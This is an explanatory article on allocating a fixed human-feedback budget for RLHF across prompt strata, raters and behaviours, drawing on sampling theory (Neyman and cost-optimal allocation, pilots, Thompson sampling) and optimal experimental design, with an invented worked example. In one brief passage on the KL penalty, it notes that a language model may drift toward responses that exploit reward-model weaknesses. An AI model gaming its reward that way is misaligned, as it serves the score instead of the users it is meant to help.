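# Allocating a fixed human feedback budget across tasks, raters and behaviours

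## What does a human feedback budget buy, and in what ways can it be divided?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers rely on it where no automatic test can tell a good answer from a bad one, as with a condolence letter or the tone of a refusal. A human feedback budget is the money a developer can spend on these judgments, and allocating it means deciding which ones to buy.

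Feedback budgets are usually spent on comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparing responses also seems to work better than scoring them. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged AI-written legal documents of three deliberately different quality levels. Lawyers who compared two documents chose the one from the higher level 67% of the time, and took a median of 1.92 minutes. Scores against a checklist put the documents in the right order only 54% of the time and took 4.73 minutes each. However, the better documents were usually longer, and a follow-up with 300 pairs suggested that length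 is associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance, so some of that advantage may reflect a preference for long answers.

### From comparisons to a trained model

In the standard method, the language model learns from comparisons indirectly, through a second model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A developer first trains the language model to imitate good example answers. Raters then compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. The reward model is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a score.

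The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

which is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the rater picks A. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices the raters really made become as probable as possible. If the rater in the example picks A, the scores move a little further apart. If the rater picks B, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, the correction goes the other way and is about 2.7 times as strong. Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 0.73, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and a score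 means nothing by itself.

In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, Liu, Shi and Sun warn, the language model may drift towards responses that exploit weaknesses of the reward model and are no better for users. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly, a method called direct preference optimization. They have to buy the same comparisons.

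Raters never see most of the responses that the reward model scores, so the reward model has to generalise from the comparisons it was trained on. Where it generalises badly, training pushes the language model towards the worse answer. A developer who buys too few judgments about medical questions will therefore measure medical answers poorly, and those errors can end up in the product.

### The budget as a sum

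To plan the spending, a developer can sort prompts into strata, meaning groups that do not overlap, such as coding or dangerous requests. The budget B is then

B = Σₕ cₕ × nₕ × mₕ

where, for each stratum h, cₕ is the price of one judgment, nₕ is the number of comparisons, and mₕ is the number of raters who judge each comparison. Ten comparisons at $4 a judgment with three raters each cost $120.

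*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a reward-model project with 40 million comparisons, writes its costs as a similar sum, taken over kinds of label (human, AI, largely automatic) instead of kinds of prompt. Its worked example goes over its $50,000 budget. Half the money goes to human labels at $0.50 each, and the other half is meant to buy 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each plus several million automatic ones at $0.01 each, but the AI labels alone cost $25,000.

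Three choices sit inside the sum: which tasks, which raters (and how many), and which behaviours.

Choosing tasks means setting nₕ for each stratum. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) divided the 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public NVIDIA dataset, into general requests (46.0%), code (21.9%), languages other than English (19.9%) and science and mathematics (12.2%). They took the prompts for these groups from two collections of real chats, so the split reflects their design rather than what any one population of users asks. Within the code group, they kept programming languages at roughly their frequency in the source, so Python makes up 38% of that group.

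The choice of raters determines both cₕ and mₕ. For the same dataset, raters of science prompts needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and three to five people judged every comparison. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, used a mix of expensive and cheap raters, with two experts and two crowd workers judging each of its 10,461 comparisons.

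Behaviours are things the model does, such as refusing, admitting ignorance or flattering, as opposed to what the user asks for. The sum has no separate term for them. A developer buys judgments about a behaviour by choosing prompts and responses that show it, or by making such prompts a separate stratum. It is easy to omit a behaviour altogether. Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts and responses with harmful or illegal content, so a reward model trained on their data can learn very little about when to refuse a dangerous request.

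### How many comparisons, and at what price

Public datasets of human preferences range from about ten thousand comparisons to a few hundred thousand. The largest in the table is Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced it and also reported counts for two older datasets, Anthropic's HH and the academic PRISM.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Raters per comparison |
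|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | at least 10 on 2,582 of its prompts |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | over 6,400 | 3 to 5 |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 227 | 4 |

The number of comparisons in a dataset can be a misleading measure of how much human feedback it required. HelpSteer3-Preference has a quarter as many comparisons as HH, but at least three raters judged each one, so it took more than 120,000 judgments, not far from HH's total. Reported sizes also mix human and machine labels. People verified fewer than 500,000 of the 40 million comparisons in the Skywork project. The number may be far lower, since Liu and colleagues report 2,000 to 3,000 human annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

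Leading AI companies keep most of their data purchases secret. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Labels also become less useful over time because developers prefer comparisons between responses from the current model or a closely related one, so they cannot stockpile judgments for years.

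A fair guess is that an ordinary rater costs a dollar or a little more per comparison. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated $1.30 to $1.55. They divided the reported crowd-worker bill for an earlier data collection, at least $60,000, by the number of examples it produced. Their estimate covers only the labour cost of replicating that collection, and it rests on a single project from 2022. Lambert gives a similar figure for 2026 of $1 or more per prompt, sometimes above $10, compared with less than one cent for a judgment by an AI model. The Skywork team estimated less, $0.10 to $0.70, but some of its annotators were authors who worked unpaid.

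Banerjee and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on comparisons from the HelpSteer3 data, which cost $1.30 each. Budgets of $100 to $1,000 paid for 76 to 769 comparisons and left the models close to where they had started. Helpfulness clearly improved only at the next budget they tried, $13,000 for 10,000 comparisons.

Expert prices vary much more, because both the hourly rate and the time per comparison vary. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from a data company at $125 an hour and that of lawyers from large firms at $1,000. At the median time of 1.92 minutes, one comparison costs $4 from the first group and $32 from the second. The average over the whole study, including the slower checklist scores, was about $16 per judgment, though much of the work was unpaid. In medicine, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a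 study of AI advice on how urgently patients need care, paid American physicians $200 an hour and others $125. The physicians who checked data for *ProMedical* (2026) spent about 30 minutes on each comparison, using a detailed list of criteria, and received $4 for it, or $8 an hour. The same half hour at the American rate would have cost $100, so a price per expert label means little without the time per label and the hourly rate.

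### A worked example: $48,700 and four kinds of prompt

Suppose a developer has $48,700 and sorts prompts into four strata. The developer and the numbers are invented, but the prices are within the range of the real ones above.

| Stratum | Share of prompts | Reward model's error rate | Standard deviation | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation | 70% | 10% | 0.3 | $1 |
| Coding | 25% | 20% | 0.4 | $4 |
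| Medical and legal advice | 4.5% | 20% | 0.4 | $16 |
| Dangerous requests | 0.5% | 50% | 0.5 | $4 |

The reward model makes an error on a comparison when it gives the higher score to the response that a careful rater would reject. An error rate of 50% on dangerous requests is therefore no better than chance. If an error counts as 1 and a correct choice as 0, the standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies between comparisons. For an error rate p, it equals √(p(1 − p)), so an error rate of 10% gives √0.09 = 0.3, and the maximum is 0.5, at an error rate of 50%.

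The error rate across all prompts is 13.15%, of which dangerous requests contribute only 0.25 percentage points. If the reward model made no errors on them, the overall rate would fall to 12.9%, and a developer who tracked only that rate might not notice the change.

With one rater per comparison, the simplest way to spend the money is uniform sampling, in which every comparison in the pool has the same chance of being selected. The average label then costs $2.44, so the budget pays for about 19,960 labels. Around 100 of them will concern dangerous requests, give or take about 10 by chance. Chance matters more in a small pilot, where a uniform sample of 200 comparisons would contain no dangerous requests 37% of the time.

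Under proportional allocation, the developer sets each stratum's share of the labels equal to its share of the prompts. Uniform sampling matches those shares only on average, but with proportional allocation a pilot of 200 always includes one dangerous request. Both methods reproduce the mix of prompts in the pool, which may differ from what users send. If the developer had filtered out unsafe prompts beforehand, as Wang and colleagues did, neither method would select any.

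Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of labels, whatever its size. One label from each of the four strata costs $25 in total, so $48,700 buys 1,948 from each.

| Stratum | Proportional: labels | Proportional: cost | Equal: labels | Equal: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation | 13,971 | $13,971 | 1,948 | $1,948 |
| Coding | 4,990 | $19,960 | 1,948 | $7,792 |
| Medical and legal advice | 898 | $14,368 | 1,948 | $31,168 |
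| Dangerous requests | 100 | $400 | 1,948 | $7,792 |

"Equal" and "proportional" here describe how labels are divided, not dollars, which matters because label prices differ sixteenfold. Equal allocation spends 64% of the money on medical and legal advice. Dividing the dollars in proportion to the shares of prompts would provide about $2,190 for medical and legal advice, enough for 136 labels, compared with 898 under proportional allocation of labels.

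If three people judged every comparison, proportional allocation would cover about 6,650 comparisons, and only 33 of them would involve dangerous requests. Neither proportional nor equal allocation uses the error rates or standard deviations in the first table. The cost-optimal rule from sampling theory does use standard deviations, setting the number of labels for each category in proportion to its share times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the price.

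## How does sampling theory divide a budget between groups?

Sampling theory is the branch of statistics concerned with learning about a population from a part of it. In the 1920s, its usual method for stratified surveys was proportional allocation, which the English statistician Arthur Bowley set out in 1926. Neyman (1934) showed that a survey becomes more precise if strata with more varied members get more than their proportional share. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history from Statistics Canada, Alexander Tchuprow had derived the same rule in a 1923 paper that became known only after Neyman's. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) still regard Neyman's paper as pivotal because it turned the mathematics into workable plans for large surveys.

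### Deriving the cost-optimal rule

Suppose the developer with $48,700 wants to measure the reward model's error rate across all prompts. Raters judge a sample of comparisons, and the developer counts the reward model's errors. These labels are used to test a finished model, so a rule for dividing the budget here may not suit labels used for training.

For each stratum h, let Wₕ be its share of prompts, Sₕ the standard deviation of the errors, cₕ the price of a label and nₕ the number of labels, with one rater per comparison. The estimate is a weighted sum:

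estimate = Σₕ Wₕ × (error rate among the nₕ labels from stratum h)

Each stratum's weight is its share of the prompts, regardless of its share of the labels, so an uneven sample changes the estimate's random error but does not bias it.

An average of nₕ independent labels has variance Sₕ²/nₕ. Multiplying the average by Wₕ multiplies its variance by Wₕ², and the variances of independent strata add up:

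V = Σₕ Wₕ²Sₕ² / nₕ

(This omits a correction that matters only when the sample uses up a large part of the pool.)

The developer wants the smallest V that costs exactly B = Σₕ cₕnₕ. The standard tool for a problem of this kind is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that attaches a penalty to overspending:

L = Σₕ Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ + λ(Σₕ cₕnₕ − B)

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to every nₕ is zero:

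−Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ² + λcₕ = 0, so nₕ = WₕSₕ / √(λcₕ)

Putting this nₕ into the budget equation gives √λ = Σₖ WₖSₖ√cₖ / B, where k runs over all the strata. The number of labels for each stratum is then

nₕ = B × (WₕSₕ/√cₕ) / Σₖ WₖSₖ√cₖ

and the variance it leaves is (Σₖ WₖSₖ√cₖ)² / B.

The zero-derivative condition can be rearranged as Wₕ²Sₕ²/(cₕnₕ²) = λ. The left side is the reduction in variance from spending one more dollar on stratum h, so at the best allocation this reduction is the same in every stratum. If a dollar reduced variance more in coding than in conversation, the developer could improve the estimate by moving a dollar from conversation to coding.

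Neyman fixed the number of sampled units and did not include prices. When prices are equal, the cₕ cancel and labels go to strata in proportion to WₕSₕ, which is Neyman allocation. Mahalanobis, who designed crop surveys in India, worked out cost and variance functions for surveys in 1944. In *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata* (2005), Kadane described the version with the square root of cost as the current method.

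Because of the square root, a stratum whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many of them, other things being equal, and so takes twice as much money. The square root comes from diminishing returns. The benefit of one more label is inversely proportional to the square of the number already bought, so halving the number of labels makes the next one four times as valuable, which matches its fourfold price.

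### The rule applied to the $48,700 budget

For the four strata of the running example, WₕSₕ√cₕ comes to 0.21, 0.20, 0.072 and 0.005, a total of 0.487. Dividing $48,700 by 0.487 gives 100,000, and multiplying that by a stratum's WₕSₕ/√cₕ gives its number of labels. For coding that is 100,000 × 0.25 × 0.4 / √4 = 5,000.

| | Cost-optimal | Proportional | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation | 21,000 | 13,971 | 1,948 |
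| Coding | 5,000 | 4,990 | 1,948 |
| Medical and legal advice | 450 | 898 | 1,948 |
| Dangerous requests | 125 | 100 | 1,948 |
| All labels | 26,575 | 19,959 | 7,792 |
| Standard error, overall error rate | 0.22 points | 0.24 points | 0.53 points |
| Standard error, dangerous requests only | 4.5 points | 5.0 points | 1.1 points |

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is the typical size of the chance error, here in percentage points. An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the truth, so the developer would know the overall rate of 13.15% to within about 0.4 points after cost-optimal allocation, and to within a little over one point after equal allocation.

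Equal allocation does badly because it takes only 1,948 labels from the stratum with 70% of the prompts. The developer would have to spend about $279,000 under equal allocation to match the cost-optimal result. Proportional allocation would need only about $55,800, or 15% more than the actual budget, so the optimal rule's advantage over it is worth about $7,100.

Most of that comes from moving about $7,000 from medical and legal advice, at $16 a label, to everyday conversation, at $1. Coding keeps almost exactly its proportional number of labels. Standard deviations have little influence because they vary much less than prices, which differ sixteenfold. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, any error rate between 10% and 90% gives a standard deviation between 0.3 and 0.5.

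If the developer ignored prices, allocating labels in proportion to share times standard deviation and scaling the result to fit $48,700, the standard error would be 0.25 points, slightly worse than under proportional allocation. Coding and medical labels are more variable and more expensive than conversation labels, so the developer would buy too many of them by considering only variability.

The variance also changes very slowly near its minimum. Starting from the best allocation, moving 5% of the whole budget from coding to conversation would raise the variance by only 1.2%. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a study of allocations between the proportional and the Neyman ones, proves that such a flat region exists around the best compromise. A developer can therefore round the numbers, or add some labels to a stratum for other reasons, with little loss of precision in the overall estimate.

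For dangerous requests alone, equal allocation is by far the most precise of the three, and cost-optimal allocation is only slightly better than proportional. The share of these requests enters the overall variance squared, as 0.005² = 0.000025, so a plan can be optimal for the overall rate and still leave the rate for dangerous requests very uncertain. With 125 labels, the developer could only place the reward model's error rate on dangerous requests between about 41% and 59%. Equal allocation would narrow this to between 48% and 52%. The cost-optimal rule is correct for estimating the overall rate, but a developer who cares most about dangerous requests needs a different objective, such as those used in worst-group and harm-weighted allocation.

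### Sources with the wrong mix, and effective sample size

The calculation assumes that the developer can see which stratum a comparison belongs to before paying for it, which is not always possible. One batch of chats may contain more medical questions than another, but nobody knows which chats contain them until a rater has read them. In *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026) worked out what to buy when the buyer can choose only the source and learns the stratum afterwards.

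Their central quantity is the effective sample size, the number of ideally drawn samples that would be as informative as the samples actually collected:

effective sample size = n / Σ (q²/p)

Here n is the number of samples, q is a group's share of the population of interest, p is its share of the collected sample, and the sum runs over the groups. If the two shares match in every group, the sum is 1 and every sample counts in full. Any mismatch makes the sum larger.

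In one example, a planner with $1,000 wants to estimate the average body mass index of adults in a state where 25% are physically active and 75% are not. An urban clinic charges $1 per measurement, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2, and its patients have the same mix as the state.

| Purchase | Samples | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Urban clinic only | 1,000 | 346 |
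| Rural clinic only | 500 | 500 |
| 152 urban and 424 rural | 576 | 529 |

Buying the most data gives the worst result, since only about 200 of the 1,000 urban patients belong to the inactive majority. Copying the state's mix is much better but not optimal. The optimal purchase yields about 228 active and 348 inactive people, or 39.5% and 60.5%. The sum is 0.25²/0.395 + 0.75²/0.605 = 1.088, and 576/1.088 = 529. The cheap urban samples add enough active people to make up for the mismatch with the state's mix.

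A simple average of the 576 measurements would give active people too much weight. The planner has to average each group separately and then weight the two averages by 25% and 75%, just as the stratified estimate weights strata. Harding and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows, no other way of buying measurements and estimating from them has a smaller worst-case error. If the assumed shares are wrong by up to 5% of their values, the error measure rises by roughly 30% at most. For prediction problems, they could prove only that the plan comes within a certain factor of the best.

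The example also confirms that plain matching works well, because the optimal purchase is worth only 6% more than buying from the rural clinic alone. In the running example, the 7,792 labels from equal allocation are worth about 3,510 proportionally drawn labels under the formula, and the 26,575 labels from cost-optimal allocation are worth about 24,670. These figures assume that all strata are equally variable, which is the cautious choice when nobody has measured their standard deviations.

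### Finding the standard deviations with a pilot

The developer knows the prices in advance and can count the shares, but the standard deviations depend on errors that nobody has yet observed. If the developer assumed that all four standard deviations were equal and allocated labels in proportion to share divided by the square root of price, the standard error would be 0.223 points, compared with 0.221 for the true optimum and 0.236 for proportional allocation. Adjusting for price alone achieves about 85% of the possible reduction in variance, so a developer in this position could reasonably skip measuring the standard deviations.

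Standard deviations matter more where error rates differ widely. For example, error rates of 1% and 40% give standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.49. Neyman advised estimating the standard deviations in a "preliminary enquiry", now called a pilot. The developer first labels a small sample from every stratum and computes the standard deviations, then uses the formula to divide the rest of the budget. Neyman also warned that a wrong adjustment can make the estimate less precise than proportional sampling would, and he considered proportional sampling the best general advice.

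A small pilot can easily go wrong. Ten labels from each of the four strata cost $250. If the true error rate in everyday conversation is 10%, there is a 35% chance that its ten labels contain no errors. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns no further labels to that stratum, which holds 70% of the prompts. Fifty labels from each stratum cost $1,250 and reduce that chance to about 0.5%. Even if the fifty labels from everyday conversation contained only one error, the resulting allocation would still match proportional sampling, with a standard error of 0.24 points.

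In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, Cai and Rafi (2022) studied the same danger in randomised experiments, where the treatment and control groups are the strata. They found that with a pilot of fixed size, Neyman allocation could be less precise than an even split even as the main experiment grew without limit. This was especially so if the groups had similar variances or the outcomes had heavy tails, meaning occasional extreme values. Rare errors behave like heavy-tailed outcomes, since nearly all labels are 0 and a few are 1. A small pilot is therefore especially likely to mislead a developer whose reward model is good, because its errors are rare.

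Simulations by Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, show how badly a small pilot can mislead. They used data from four field experiments and measured loss as the percentage by which the variance exceeded the variance under the true Neyman allocation. An even split lost at most 0.84% in experiments with two groups and 5.59% in a stratified one. With a pilot of 30 observations, the two-step procedure had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings, because it sometimes left a group with no observations. In the stratified experiment, its loss was 72%. Small pilots are common. In a registry of economics trials, the median pilot had about 300 observations, and a tenth of pilots had fewer than 30.

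To address this, Yamin computes a confidence interval for each standard deviation and puts its midpoint into Neyman's formula. After a tiny pilot, all the intervals are wide and their midpoints are nearly the same, so the groups stay nearly equal in size. As the pilot grows, the intervals shrink around the true values and the allocation approaches Neyman's. On average, this rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than an even split. With 500 pilot observations, it obtained 47% of the possible gain in the stratified experiment, compared with 31% for the two-step procedure.

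Yamin recommends a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations for an experiment with n in total, which is 100 out of 1,000. For the 26,575 labels in the running example, the rule gives a pilot of about 890. This is only a rough idea of the scale, because Yamin derived the rule for two groups and equal prices.

### Revising the allocation as labels arrive

A developer can update the allocation after every label instead of fixing it after one pilot. One more label in stratum h lowers the variance by Wₕ²Sₕ²/(nₕ(nₕ + 1)). Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) show in *TS-Neyman* that always buying the label with the largest reduction gives the best possible allocation at every budget, provided that prices are equal and the standard deviations are known. If prices differ, the developer divides each reduction by the label's price before comparing them.

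With unknown standard deviations, simply inserting the current estimates recreates the trouble with small pilots. A stratum whose first few labels contain no errors appears to have no variance and may never get another label, so nothing corrects the mistake. TS-Neyman avoids this with Thompson sampling, a method that makes choices by drawing at random from what is still plausible:

1. Buy at least two labels from every stratum.
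2. For each stratum, draw a random value for the variance from a distribution based on its labels so far. With few labels the distribution is wide, and high values come up often.
3. Compute the reduction for every stratum from these draws, and buy one label where it is largest.
4. Update that stratum's distribution and return to step 2.

Morikawa and colleagues tested the method on CivilComments, a public dataset of online comments, by estimating how often a fixed text classifier made mistakes. They sorted the comments into five equal groups by the classifier's confidence. The error rate was 31.2% in the least confident group and 2.1% in the most confident. The table shows each method's average squared error over 500 repetitions, divided by that of true Neyman allocation.

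| Labels | Equal | Two-step | Always the largest estimated reduction | TS-Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 600 | 1.17 | 4.73 | 9.48 | 1.02 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.73 | 33.60 | 1.08 |

No method can really beat the optimum, so the 0.90 reflects chance. The ratios for the two methods that rely on point estimates get worse as the budget grows, probably because a group that seemed free of errors at the start never gets more labels, so its uncertainty remains while the optimal method keeps improving. At 2,000 labels, the method that always followed the largest estimated reduction used 1,506 of them on the least confident group, compared with 703 for the optimum and 695 for TS-Neyman.

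These failures come from very small starting samples. In a separate simulation with normally distributed outcomes, the simple method matched the optimum with five starting labels per stratum but not with two. Rare yes-or-no errors need a larger starting sample.

TS-Neyman also assumes that the developer receives each label before ordering the next, but data vendors deliver labels in batches over several weeks. Morikawa and colleagues list batches, delays and unequal prices among the conditions that could still disrupt early allocations. They also recommend a minimum number of labels for every stratum, because a method designed to estimate a single average may neglect small groups that matter for safety or fairness.

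### Predicting the variation with a model

A developer can also use a language model's outputs to estimate where the errors will vary, without paying for human labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* to estimate a model's error on a benchmark from a small number of labelled questions. A smaller model answered every question ten times. The researchers sorted the questions into five strata by how much the ten answers differed in meaning, and kept the questions with no disagreement in their own stratum. They replaced the unknown standard deviation with √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75, where p is the average share of the ten answers that agreed with the most common one.

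The 0.75 keeps the allocation fairly close to proportional, even if the smaller model is misleading. Since √(p(1 − p)) is never more than 0.5, no stratum can get more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another, apart from rounding.

To compare ways of dividing the labels, the researchers used 3,000 questions from MMLU-Redux, a test of academic knowledge, and five budgets between 50 and 800 labels. At each budget they drew 3,000 samples and computed the average squared distance between the estimate and the model's true error over all the questions. Averaged over the budgets, the results relative to uniform sampling were:

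| Allocation across the same five strata | Squared error, uniform sampling = 100% |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| True Neyman, with known standard deviations | 82.8% |

Half the improvement thus comes from sorting the questions into strata and half from allocating more labels to the more variable strata. The difference between equal and proportional allocation is too small to be meaningful. At a budget of 100, the approximate rule appeared to beat the true Neyman allocation by five points, which only chance can explain. The approximate rule's average lead of almost eight points over proportional allocation is probably not due to chance, but it corresponds to a difference of only about 4% in the standard error.

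Across four benchmarks, the approximate rule needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels to match the precision of 30 uniformly sampled ones. A program could check the answers on all four benchmarks, which makes them an easier case than human preferences.

A model may also have scored every item already, leaving human labels only to correct its scores. For this case, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, derived a version of Neyman's rule that uses the standard deviation of the model's errors in each stratum. If the model always scores items in a stratum ten points too high, a few human labels are enough to measure the error. The stratum needs many labels if some scores are too high and others too low.

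### When the predicted variation is wrong

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested methods on datasets with complete human labels. They hid the labels and revealed only those that each method requested, up to a quarter of the items. Three datasets, including HelpSteer3, contained human preferences, and two language models scored the responses. A fourth, AttributedQA, contained answers from 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions, with human judgments of whether the cited evidence supported each answer.

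Sorting items into ten strata by automatic score, with proportional allocation, helped in every preference test. Without the strata, the squared error was 7% to 62% higher. With the strata in place, also using the scores to correct the human averages added little. Even the best fixed linear correction, computed from all the human labels, reduced the error by only 1% to 5%.

Changing the allocation had far less predictable effects. The researchers used the scores to estimate how much the human labels in each stratum would vary, then allocated labels by Neyman's rule. Compared with proportional allocation, this reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, and increased it for the other six, by up to 71.7%. On HelpSteer3, the error fell by 3% with one scoring model and by 7% with the other.

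In the most successful case, people judged every answer in five of the ten strata to be unsupported. The rule moved labels from those strata, where they were wasted, to strata where the judgments differed. The worst result came from the system "Post + reranking". The automatic scores in its highest-scoring stratum were almost 1, which implied that nearly every answer was supported and that the labels would hardly vary, so the rule cut the stratum from 25 labels to five. But people found only 77% of the answers supported, and the cut raises the standard error of the stratum's average from about 7 to 18 percentage points.

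A scoring model can therefore be fairly accurate overall but still a poor guide to allocation if its confidence is misplaced. When Liu, Zou and colleagues increased the models' confidence, the error rate rose in 26 of 27 tests. Reducing the confidence lowered the error rate in 20, mainly by bringing the allocation closer to proportional.

A pilot did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers spent about a fifth of the labels on a pilot and used its results to divide the rest. This gave a larger error than using the scores alone for all 19 question-answering systems. Averaging the pilot-based and score-based allocations reduced the error relative to the scores alone for 17 of the systems, typically by 7%, but it helped in only one of the eight preference tests.

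Pilots also made the uncertainty estimates less reliable. With the averaged allocations, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time. This is partly because the pilot's results affect how much weight they receive. If a pilot happens to find no errors in a stratum, the stratum gets few further labels, so the error-free pilot labels dominate its average. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation within score strata and changing it only when there is evidence that another allocation does better.

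The best allocation also depends on how the developer will use the estimates. With 250 labels per system, the score-based allocation measured most of the 19 systems more precisely than proportional allocation did, but it identified the best system less often, in 97.2% of repetitions compared with 99.1%. Identifying the best system depends on the differences between systems, and the estimated differences near the top may not be more accurate even when the error is lower for most systems.

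## Does a rule made for estimating averages work for training a reward model?

Training labels change the reward model instead of just measuring it, and the developer wants the model to make few errors on unlabelled comparisons. No published experiment appears to have compared Neyman's rule with proportional allocation for dividing a reward model's training budget.

Neyman's rule can go wrong in training because it assigns more labels where errors vary more, even if those labels can't reduce the errors. Suppose raters disagree at random about the tone of condolence letters. The reward model's errors there have a standard deviation close to the maximum of 0.5, so the rule assigns many labels to these letters. The labels would measure the error rate well, but training on them could not lower it because the raters' choices contain no pattern to learn.

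An uneven sample does not bias a properly weighted average, but it does change a trained model. The developer can weight each label by the ratio of its stratum's share of prompts to that stratum's share of labels, but a few very large weights make training unstable. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) found in *Representation Matters* that such reweighting can help groups with too little data, though less than a well-divided training set does.

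Finally, a label in one stratum can change the reward model's scores in another. For example, comparisons of code may improve or worsen its scoring of mathematics. The classical formula has no term for this because, when estimating averages, measuring errors on code gives no information about errors on mathematics.

### How much one comparison teaches

Statisticians have a standard measure of what an observation reveals about a model's parameters, called Fisher information. It is easiest to compute for a linear reward model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features:

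r = β · φ

Here φ is a list of numbers describing a prompt and response, and β is the list of weights learned in training. Reward models built from language models have this form in their last layer. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, φ has 4,096 numbers, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey for statisticians.

Let d be the features of response A minus those of response B. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that the rater picks A as p = 1/(1 + e^(−β·d)). Let h be 1 if the rater picks A and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the log-probability of the rater's choice with respect to β is (h − p)d. Its average is zero, and its variance is the Fisher information of the comparison:

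information = p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

The product d dᵀ is a square table with a row and a column for every feature. Adding these tables over all comparisons gives a matrix M. With many comparisons, the inverse of M approximates the variances of the estimated weights, so the more information M contains, the more precise the weights are.

With a single feature whose weight is 1, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)d², and d is also the difference in reward:

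| Difference in reward | Chance that the rater picks the better response | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

A reward model learns little from a comparison whose outcome it can already predict with near certainty. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. The model also learns nothing from comparing two identical responses, even though the outcome is as uncertain as it can be. The most informative pairs differ a lot in their features but little in their total reward, such as an accurate but curt answer and a warm but vague one. The rater's choice then shows how much accuracy matters relative to warmth.

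The expression p(1 − p) also appears in the cost-optimal rule, where p is the reward model's error rate. When that variance is high, each label reveals *less* about the average, so the developer needs more labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, p is the probability that a rater makes a given choice, and each label reveals *more* about the weights when the variance is high. The shared formula therefore doesn't justify using Neyman allocation for training.

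### D-optimal design

To choose a whole set of comparisons, the developer has to reduce M to a single number. D-optimal design picks the set that maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. This criterion favours varied comparisons. Suppose there are two unrelated features and 100 comparisons, each carrying one unit of information about one of them. If all 100 concern the same feature, the determinant is 100 × 0 = 0. A split of 90 and 10 gives 900, and an even split gives 2,500.

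If each stratum depended on one feature of its own, the determinant would be proportional to the product of the nₕ, which is largest for a fixed budget when every stratum gets the same amount of money. With $48,700, that is $12,175 each, which buys 12,175 labels for everyday conversation, 3,044 for coding, 761 for medical and legal advice and 3,044 for dangerous requests. The shares of prompts don't affect this split, because the criterion depends only on how precisely the weights are estimated, whether or not users' prompts depend on them.

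Other criteria include A-optimal design, which minimises the sum of the variances of the weights, and G-optimal design, which minimises the variance of predictions for chosen new cases. Shen and colleagues preferred the determinant partly because it does not require specifying those cases. A developer who knows what users ask has a reason to prefer a criterion based on predictions.

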